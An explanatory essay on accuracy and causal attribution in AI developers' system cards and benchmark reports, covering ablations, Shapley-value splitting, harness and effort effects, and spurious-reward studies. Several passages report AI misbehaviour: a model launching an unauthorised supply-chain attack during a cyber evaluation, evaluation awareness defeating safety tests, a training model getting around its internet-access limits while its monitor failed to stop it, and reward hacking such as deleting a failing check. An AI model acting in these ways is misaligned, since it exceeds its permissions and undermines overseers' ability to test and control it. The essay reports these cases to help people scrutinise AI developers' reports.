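# Accuracy and causal attribution in AI developers' capability and safety reports

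## What do AI developers report about their models, and who checks it?

Companies that build large AI models publish reports in which they give a model's scores on tests of ability, describe how it responds to dangerous requests, and state how much risk they believe it poses. Often they also explain why a result improved. Buyers, journalists, researchers and governments rely on these reports because outsiders rarely have the access, money or time to repeat the tests. The public's main evidence about an AI model therefore comes from the company that sells it. It can be hard to tell whether the figures are accurate, and it is usually harder to tell whether the company is right about what caused the results.

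### The documents

The custom began in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone who released a machine-learning model should attach a one- or two-page record called a model card. The card would state what the model was for, what data its makers had tested it on, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs.

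Developers now publish a much larger report with each new model, covering tests of its abilities, safety and limits. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) call this report a system card, and Google still calls it a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 9, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new card at length). Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Fable is the version for general use, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

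Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic issued corrections. It had mislabeled figures in three sections as "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and had named the wrong effort setting as the one at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. These errors are minor, and readers know of them only because Anthropic listed them. Many larger doubts about AI reporting also concern Anthropic because it discloses so much detail, and critics would find less to question in a developer that published less. In February 2026, thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's system for deciding on releases had broken down, and that everyone else's was worse.

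The company's safety framework, which underlies the card, sets out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both rely on thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, the company is committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, treats the August 2026 risk report as necessary reading alongside the card. Developers also publish test results in launch posts, the announcements on their websites, alongside prices and customers' praise.

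### Four kinds of claim

A sentence in these documents may be a measurement, a comparison, a causal attribution or a judgement, and each needs different evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has examples of all four, which thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes. Most come from one exercise on biological threats, in which teams used the model to work on a scenario and graders scored their reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

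The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, and 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Both figures are soft measurements because they are based on opinions rather than timed trials.

Anthropic compared the 15 days with a figure of 8.4 for another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5. Any error in either number also affects the comparison, which is valid only if the tasks, teams and graders were alike both times.

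The teams also ran into serious practical problems. Anthropic described these as "not necessarily attributable to model capability" and attributed them to the products and tools through which the teams used the model. This is a causal attribution, meaning a statement that a result came about wholly or partly because of a named factor. Checking it would require knowing how the same teams would have done with the same model and better tools. Measurements don't depend on such a counterfactual. The words "not necessarily" also make the statement very hard to refute, and it takes some work to establish what would make a claim like "primarily due to" true.

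Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low". Staff reach this rating by weighing many test results, so people who accept every result can still disagree about the rating. Thezvi tentatively agreed about misalignment, but rejected Anthropic's decision that the model fell short of one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

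In practice, companies mix these kinds of claim. In the launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", which combines a judgement ("low") with a comparison ("similar"). Anthropic then added that Fable 5's alignment would be similar too, since the underlying model is the same. That is a reasonable inference, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a test result.

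### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any organised test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one number per model using the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.

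A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was relying on impressions instead, with no sign of a fix.

The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which a model takes a test. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a careful comparison uses the same harness for every model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it announced that the model had beaten other leading models "run on the same harness" on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. In the same sentence, which Thezvi quotes in full in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, but the phrase about the harness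 applies only to the general-purpose models.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which lets the model recall answers it was supposed to work out. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might delete a check that its program keeps failing.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. The UK's AI Security Institute encountered a case in September 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that the model launched a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) without authorisation, while its written reasoning often described the environment as simulated. The test could not show whether the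 model attacked because it thought the setting was simulated or would do the same in the real world.

### Who writes the reports and who tests the models

Employees of the developer write the reports and run most of the tests. Thezvi described Anthropic's procedure as it stood in February 2026. A team called Takeoff Intel evaluates the model for specific dangerous capabilities. Another internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviews and criticises the findings, which then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the decision. Claude did much of the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next threshold for autonomous research, the company went ahead based on a survey of its own staff.

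At OpenAI, a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also has final approval of safety decisions, according to Wallstreetcn. Paul Christiano, a prominent sceptic who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote on joining that a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

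Some outside organisations also test models, but before release they need the developer to give them access, and the developer largely decides which version they test and for how long. According to thezvi, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to judge danger, but the results are less useful for checking the figures in the card because they describe a somewhat different model. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, had only a short time to test GPT-6 Astra. Wallstreetcn reports that Apollo concluded the model's evaluation awareness was so high and the testing time so short that good behaviour in the tests could not show whether the model was aligned.

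Governments also test models, but the public may not see the results. *AI #172*, by thezvi, reports that in June 2026 the US government told CAISI, its own testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations. Later that year, President Trump drew up a document in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware (*Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). Because outsiders have so little independent access, they depend on what the companies choose to disclose, which makes reporting standards important.

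### What the companies stand to gain

High scores attract customers and matter to investors, especially when a company is about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed to do so in June 2026, and by October Anthropic was preparing its own offering. A company that can show regulators careful testing and low risk has a better case for being allowed to regulate itself.

The company's own safety rules, however, give it an incentive to report weaknesses, because a model that crosses a threshold requires extra safeguards, which cost money and annoy users. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. This admission, which would be damaging in an advertisement, appears in the section on biological threats, where it supports Anthropic's decision that the model stays below the second biological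 threshold.

The graders' scores still support the finding, since no team received more than 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan. thezvi agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. If nobody sets that number beforehand, the company can judge almost any result acceptable.

Companies sometimes act against their commercial interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI called off the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

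### The resignation of David Robinson

That same week David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had overseen the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. He gave his reasons in an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

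Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He objected in particular to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this all but guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He pointed to two failures from 2026. In the summer, OpenAI accidentally let loose a group of AI agents in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Later, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as it should have.

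He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with enough backup that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Yet as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He had thought about staying to push for change from inside. But Globes reports that he and his colleagues were so busy with launches that they had almost no time to consider larger changes.

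Robinson's essay criticises a culture, and none of the press accounts of it reports an allegation that OpenAI published false figures. But he does argue that a high score on a safety test gives no assurance about behaviour in real use, because a model may recognise the test and act differently afterwards. A correct score can therefore still give readers false reassurance. His account of the workload is also relevant, though less directly, because testing a causal claim takes extra experiments, which a team with no slack between launches will find hard to run.

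OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. In a statement carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, the company also said that it halts training runs or withholds models when it has to go slower. The cancelled Astra launch is some evidence of this, but it doesn't address the complaint about how little time remains between the launches that do go ahead.

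People who know the company well disagreed about the essay. Wallstreetcn reports that Joshua Achiam, who had spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed with its central criticism, that safety practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, said that aviation had learned its safety lessons from disasters over decades, and that AI cannot do the same. The pseudonymous commentator roon thought there was nothing to regret, because iterative deployment had been a great success.

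## What would have to be true for "primarily due to" to be right?

A change to a model caused a higher score if the score would have been lower without the change. The size of the effect is the difference between the score the developer measured and the score it would have measured without the change, with everything else the same. Statisticians call the hypothetical case without the change the counterfactual. A developer that has trained only one model has only the first score, and must find the second by experiment or guess it.

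Developers also need to specify what "without the change" means. Suppose a company trains a model on a new collection of mathematics problems and the model's score rises. The company could compare it with a model that didn't go through this stage of training, or with one trained on the old problems for the same computing time. Both comparisons would be correct, but the new collection might look very valuable in the first and nearly useless in the second.

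The usual experiment is an ablation, which removes or adds one factor and holds the others fixed. Comparing this year's model with last year's gives much weaker evidence, because the two differ in many ways at once. If a developer credits a new training method, but the new model also had twice as long to think about each question, thinking time is a confounder, because it changed along with the training method and could explain the result instead.

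### Dividing a gain between two changes

Saying that a gain is "due to" a factor requires one counterfactual, but saying that it is "primarily due to" that factor also requires a total effect (the gain on a stated test from a stated baseline), a list of all the factors that contributed, and a rule for dividing the total among them. If the list is incomplete, the factors on it get credit that belongs to the missing ones. The rule is necessary because factors often interact, so the effect of one depends on whether another is present.

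An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. A model scores 40 on some test. With change A alone it scores 50, with change B alone 48, and with both 70. A might be a larger set of practice problems, and B a training method that works much better when there are many problems. The total gain is 30 points, and there are several ways to share it out:

| Way of counting | A | B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
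| Add each alone to the baseline | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Remove each from the finished model | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Add A first, then B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Add B first, then A | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Average the two orders | 16 | 14 | 30 |

Adding each change to the baseline separately accounts for only 18 of the 30 points gained. The other 12 appear only when both changes are present. Removing each change separately from the finished model counts those 12 points twice, so the two effects add up to 42 points. The team behind A could truthfully report that removing its work eliminates 73% of the gain, and the team behind B could truthfully report 67%. Each might feel entitled to write "primarily". The dispute over whether researchers or AI tools sped up Anthropic's research has the same structure if the researchers and tools make each other more productive.

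The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. It averages what a driver adds over every order in which the drivers could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n drivers, S is any group of drivers that excludes driver i, and v(S) is the score with only the drivers in S present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the drivers in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the formula gives ½(50 − 40) + ½(70 − 48) = 16.

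Banks have a similar problem when they must explain why a forecast changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that changing the inputs one at a time, in any order, gives shares that add up exactly to the total, but that the shares depend on the order. Averaging the shares across orders removes this dependence and keeps the sum right.

The formula does this by convention, though, and someone could reasonably reject the convention. It gives every order equal weight, although the company made its changes in only one order. It also divides an interaction equally among the drivers involved, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains, so A and B each get 6 of the 12 shared points. If the larger set of problems had been available for years and B was the new idea, one could argue for giving all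 12 to B.

The shares also depend on how the developer lists the drivers. Suppose B consists of two parts that have no effect unless both are present, and the developer lists them separately. The 12 shared points now go to three drivers, 4 each. A's share drops to 14 and the two parts of B get 16 between them, so the "primary" cause changes even though the scores stay the same.

Because a Shapley value is an average, a driver with a value near zero may do nothing, or it may help in some combinations and do equal harm in others. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies the formula to the wording of prompts, therefore also reports each factor's effect alone and the loss when it is left out of the full set. For A, whose Shapley value is 16, these would be 10 and 22, so a reader could see how much A's effect depends on the other drivers.

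One way to avoid arguing about the rule is to reserve "primarily" for a driver that accounts for more than half the gain in every order, which neither A nor B does.

### PPO and TRPO

Researchers were crediting the wrong causes long before AI companies published system cards. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, wrote that authors often introduced many tweaks at once without proper ablations, so readers could not tell which of them had produced the gain. In one of their examples, Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements in language modelling. The original researchers had credited complex new network designs, but Melis and colleagues found that better tuning of the settings was responsible. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

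Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to speculation that authors present as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks easier to train, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". The paper did not define this term precisely enough to test the claim, but others later repeated the claim as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt admitted doing much the same in their own papers.

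The best-documented case is from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Two methods, TRPO and the newer PPO, limit how much the program's behaviour can change in one training step. PPO does this by clipping, which gives the program no further credit for changing an action's probability once it has changed by more than a set ratio. PPO usually scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely believed that clipping was the reason.

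*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the standard PPO code also contained nine refinements that the original PPO paper left out or barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The researchers wrote a version of PPO without the refinements and a version of TRPO with them, so that they could compare all four combinations. They trained at least 80 agents for each score, on tasks that required simulated bodies to move about. The last two columns below apply the Shapley formula to their scores.

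| Task | TRPO | PPO, no refinements | TRPO with refinements | PPO | Share of the method | Share of the refinements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 2791 | 2735 | 3050 | 3292 | 93 | 408 |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2142 | 2466 | 2513 | 73 | 397 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1030 | 806 | −68 | 288 |

On Humanoid, once the refinements are in place, switching from TRPO to PPO, the method everyone credited, lowers the score by 224 points, so PPO's share of the gain is negative. The refinements account for more than half the gain on all three tasks, whichever change is made first, although in one order on Walker2d their share is only 52%, which is too close to half to distinguish given the margins of error. "Primarily due to the refinements" is therefore about as well supported as such a claim can be.

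The comparison is imperfect because the two methods were not modified in exactly the same way. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of refinements for TRPO and added one that PPO cannot use. They also tried PPO with the refinements but without clipping. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly above standard PPO, but only 2867 on Walker2d, where standard PPO scored 3292.

### When random rewards work almost as well

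Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the model's score then goes up, the natural explanation is that it learned from feedback about which answers were right.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random instead of using the checker. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

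Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points compared with no training, and by 7.7 points compared with the same training using random rewards. A report that credited the gain primarily to correct feedback would therefore have been wrong, although an ablation that removed the whole training stage would have seemed to confirm that claim. On Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, random rewards produced little gain or lowered the scores.

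Shao and colleagues thought Qwen's score rose because training had amplified a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its working in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and these answers were right more often than the others. After training with spurious rewards, it wrote Python in around 90% or more of its answers. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when they rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

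In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attributed the amplification to clipping, which the training method borrows from PPO. With a limit of 20%, one step can raise an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.05 to 0.06. Over many steps, this could favour answers the model already tended to give. When they turned clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, ran the random-reward training several times each with and without clipping, and found nearly the opposite. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping took effect at most 0.2% of the time, and they calculated that it contributed less than a seventeenth as much to the training signal as the rest did. They suggested instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, which leaves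 fewer wrong ones for the random rewards to reinforce.

Others thought the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only training with correct rewards gave steady gains. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found components in the trained model that appear to trigger the recall of stored answers. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests by turning these components up or down.

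The starting score is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse when questions were wrapped in the official chat template than when they were given alone. Some of the apparent learning is therefore the model getting used to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that the baselines in a number of reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, understated what the original model could do.

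Chen and colleagues argued that contamination could not be the explanation, because they also saw gains on a version of Llama. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, by their own account, both the model that version was built from and the model it learned from showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using synthetic arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its initial training and one from early in the next stage, which uses more task-focused material. Both versions then trained on the same written answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With another set, the later version gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Since the training was identical,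 the difference must come from the models.

A single run can distort these averages, however. In the group with the 4.5-point average, one of the 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. This is similar to what Wu and colleagues saw on their clean problems, where random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The studies do establish that the effect of a training method depends strongly on the model it starts from. A developer that measures how much a method helps one model therefore can't assume it will help the next one as much.

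### Where did algorithmic progress come from?

The same difficulties affect estimates of how quickly AI methods are improving. Researchers usually take the increase in ability, subtract what the increase in computing power would explain, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity. The remainder includes every driver nobody thought to list and any error in the figure for computing power. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of past language models that improved methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

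Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this number by ablation. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations and measured how much computing each innovation saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a combined saving of 21.7 times, but a model trained with all the innovations saved only 7.9 times. The combined saving was smaller because the innovations partly duplicated each other's effects, unlike A and B in the invented example, which reinforced each other.

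That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, and they traced much of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a more demanding one. Extrapolating that trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352. The transformer and a smaller improvement, a better balance between model size and data, together account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The full reconstruction comes to a factor of 3,360, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times as large.

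The 88% depends on a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A driver's share can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that one series of modern models improves by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate of progress due to better algorithms therefore has to specify the starting algorithm.

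Their experiments left out training data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested its effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model with each of the 49 combinations. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

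Multiplying these figures gives about 44. The measured improvement with both together was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years, so the gains from data and recipes also overlapped. If both single figures start from the 2019 baseline, data accounts for most of the combined gain in either order, but its share (again in logarithms) is 92% when it is counted first and only 52% when it is counted last.

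It also comes from small models answering fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and his co-author say that a coding benchmark would probably have favoured quite different data. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot detect. In light of this kind of research, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, since most of it might come from better data.

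### What evidence supports which wording

A developer can rarely afford a complete ablation of a frontier model, because the number of combinations doubles with each added driver. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) describes a medical analysis with seven factors that needed results for all 128 combinations. A statistician can compute those from a fitted model, but an AI developer would have to train 128 models, preferably several times each, since scores also vary by chance.

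Even academic studies of small networks run into this limit. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test all combinations of only four of PPO's nine refinements. They ran each of those 16 combinations five times at every learning rate they tried. Testing all nine refinements would have required 512 combinations. Patel and his co-author trained each of their 49 combinations only once, with about 1/4,000 of the computation that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a 2023 model.

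But a developer doesn't need to test every combination of changes to say something useful. It can group its changes into two bundles, such as new data and new methods, and train four models, one for each combination of the bundles. Or it can train one extra model without the driver it wants to credit, which at least gives the left-out effect. Some drivers can be tested without any training. If a new model came with a better harness or more thinking time, the developer can run the same model again with the old harness or the old time limit. This takes much less compute than training, so the developer has little excuse for crediting the model without checking.

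The evidence that a developer might offer runs roughly from strongest to weakest as follows, with the boldest wording that each kind would justify:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Randomised or controlled ablation of the main drivers, at full scale and with repeated runs | "Primarily due to X", with X's share and the rule for dividing the gain |
| Partial ablation on smaller models | "In smaller models, X accounted for most of the gain" |
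| Before-and-after comparison | "The score rose after we introduced X, and Y and Z changed too" |
| Interviews with staff | "Our engineers think X mattered most" |
| Judgement with no stated basis | "We believe X helped" |

Randomisation belongs in the top row because some claims are about people, such as whether an AI tool makes programmers faster. An experimenter can't hold a programmer's skill and motivation fixed like a dataset, but assigning the tool at random makes the groups with and without it alike on average.

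Small-scale ablation will often be the best evidence available for a frontier model, but a causal claim based on it should still mention the scale. An experimenter who looked only at the smallest models would have badly underestimated the transformer, and might have discarded an idea that helps only in large ones.

A before-and-after comparison alone shows only that the score went up. If the developer also lists everything else that changed, readers can judge how likely each of those changes is to have contributed to the increase.

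Engineers who built a model know things that outsiders don't, including which changes were made and which ones disappointed in early tests. Interviewing them is a good way to list the drivers of a gain, but a poor way to divide the gain among those drivers, because the engineers have seen the changes made in only one order and people tend to remember their own part best. Experts can get the division wrong, as researchers did when they credited PPO's gains to its clipping.

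When a report doesn't explain its judgement, readers can't tell whether it is based on evidence or is a guess. The company may have run careful ablations and kept them secret so that competitors couldn't learn from them, in which case "primarily due to" could be true.

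## How much of a benchmark gain comes from a better model?

A developer can raise a benchmark score without improving the model by running it in better software, letting it work longer, or allowing it more attempts. The training data may have included some of the test questions, the grading may be faulty, and the developer chooses which results to publish. Chance also affects every score. All of this can happen without cheating by the model or its developer, and a reader who ignores it will give the model too much credit, or occasionally too little.

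### The software around the model

ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes puzzle tests for AI, runs the same model in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the test, using what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. The model scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness, according to the same ARC Prize announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

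The standard harness and the adapter differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had pressed for this change in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products that keep the reasoning and summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote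 only about a sixth as much.

Other companies' models show similar gaps. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from thezvi, and those for Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
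| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points in the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapter.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score matters more. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for everyone, and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models like that. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a further dispute over whether ARC Prize used an outdated version of OpenAI's interface. A customer choosing a product should probably look at the adapter score. But each company has its own adapter, so the right-hand column compares combinations of model and software.

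People can easily mix scores from the two harnesses by accident. The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without mentioning a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published both scores the same day. But the table in ARC Prize's *Results* has one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and no harness label, so OpenAI's score seems to rise from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September.

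Most of that jump probably came from the better model. In the standard harness, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra adds 55 points, and the adapter then adds another 37. If the adapter were added first, the model would still account for most of the gain unless the adapter could have raised GPT-5.6 Sol above about 54%. That seems unlikely, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's own settings.

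The harness accounts for at least 80% of the gain from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, whether the harness or the model is changed first.

The harness, the software that runs the model, also affects results in tests that developers run for safety purposes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a task in which a model speeds up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness, below the 8-hour mark, and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one, above the 40-hour mark.

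Mythos Preview's result in the standard harness was 399 times, about double that of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had a higher result in the experimental harness, so comparing Mythos Preview with that figure would make the newer and stronger model seem worse. Anthropic published both figures for Opus 4.6. It did not use this group of tests to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed its research threshold, because recent models pass nearly all of them.

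Access to tools can matter just as much. On the Chartography benchmark, thezvi lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64% without tools and 89% with them, and Fable 5.2 at 73% and 92%. Giving Opus 5.5 tools raised its score by 25 points, while switching to the newer Fable 5.2 added 9 points without tools and 3 with them.

### Effort and attempts

Most current models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, a bigger difference than the adapter makes at maximum effort. With the adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. More effort apparently adds little with the adapter because the model keeps its earlier reasoning and doesn't have to work out the game afresh each turn.

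More reasoning effort did not always raise the score or the cost. The model scored 35.2% in the standard harness with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. The run at maximum effort cost $26,098, less than any other run in that harness.

A model's effort setting can decide whether it ranks first. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 leads the general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points. One setting lower, the leading models are tied at 62, according to thezvi. On another test, AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 scored 9 points higher than an earlier Claude model, a gain he attributes essentially to spending more.

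When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Chan noticed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering and the rival models had not. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o by the same method as the rivals, it scored 87.2%, against 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The difference in method accounted for 1.5 points of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead. OpenAI's caption mentioned GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it.

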